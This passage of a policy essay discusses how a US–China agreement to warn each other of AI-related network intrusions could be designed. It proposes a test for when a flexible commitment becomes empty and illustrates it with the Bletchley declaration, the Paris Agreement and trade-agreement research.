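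Much else can differ. The United States could rely on a statute, an executive order or conditions in its agreements with developers, and China could amend its cyber-incident measures. The first report could come from a developer in one country and a network operator in the other. China could keep every warning secret while the United States published a summary once the danger had passed, if they agreed beforehand on what it could contain. A warning need not reveal how a model works. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. That could mean when the intrusion happened, which networks it affected and how to block the intruder.

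### When does flexibility empty a promise?

A flexible commitment is empty if nothing a government is likely to do would breach it. "Each side will report incidents that it considers serious" is empty in this sense, because a government that stays silent can always reply that it did not consider the incident serious. "Each side will warn the other within 24 hours of discovering that a model from its country has entered the other's networks without permission" is a useful commitment, because a single nervous official could breach it by delaying the warning past the deadline.

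By the same test, Bletchley's promise to act "as appropriate" is nearly empty. So is China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons, which covers only weapons that combine five features, a combination no army is likely to build. The Paris Agreement has mixed results because a country can miss its climate target without breaching the agreement but must still submit a plan. Several dozen governments hadn't submitted theirs months after the deadline.

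Downs and colleagues warned that even a promise that somebody could break may change nothing. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff*, a study of trade agreements, distinguishes depth on paper, meaning what the text says, from depth in practice, meaning what members do. Negotiators can settle depth on paper by naming the threshold, the deadline and the telephone number, but depth in practice will depend on whether the first American or Chinese official with bad news calls the other side.
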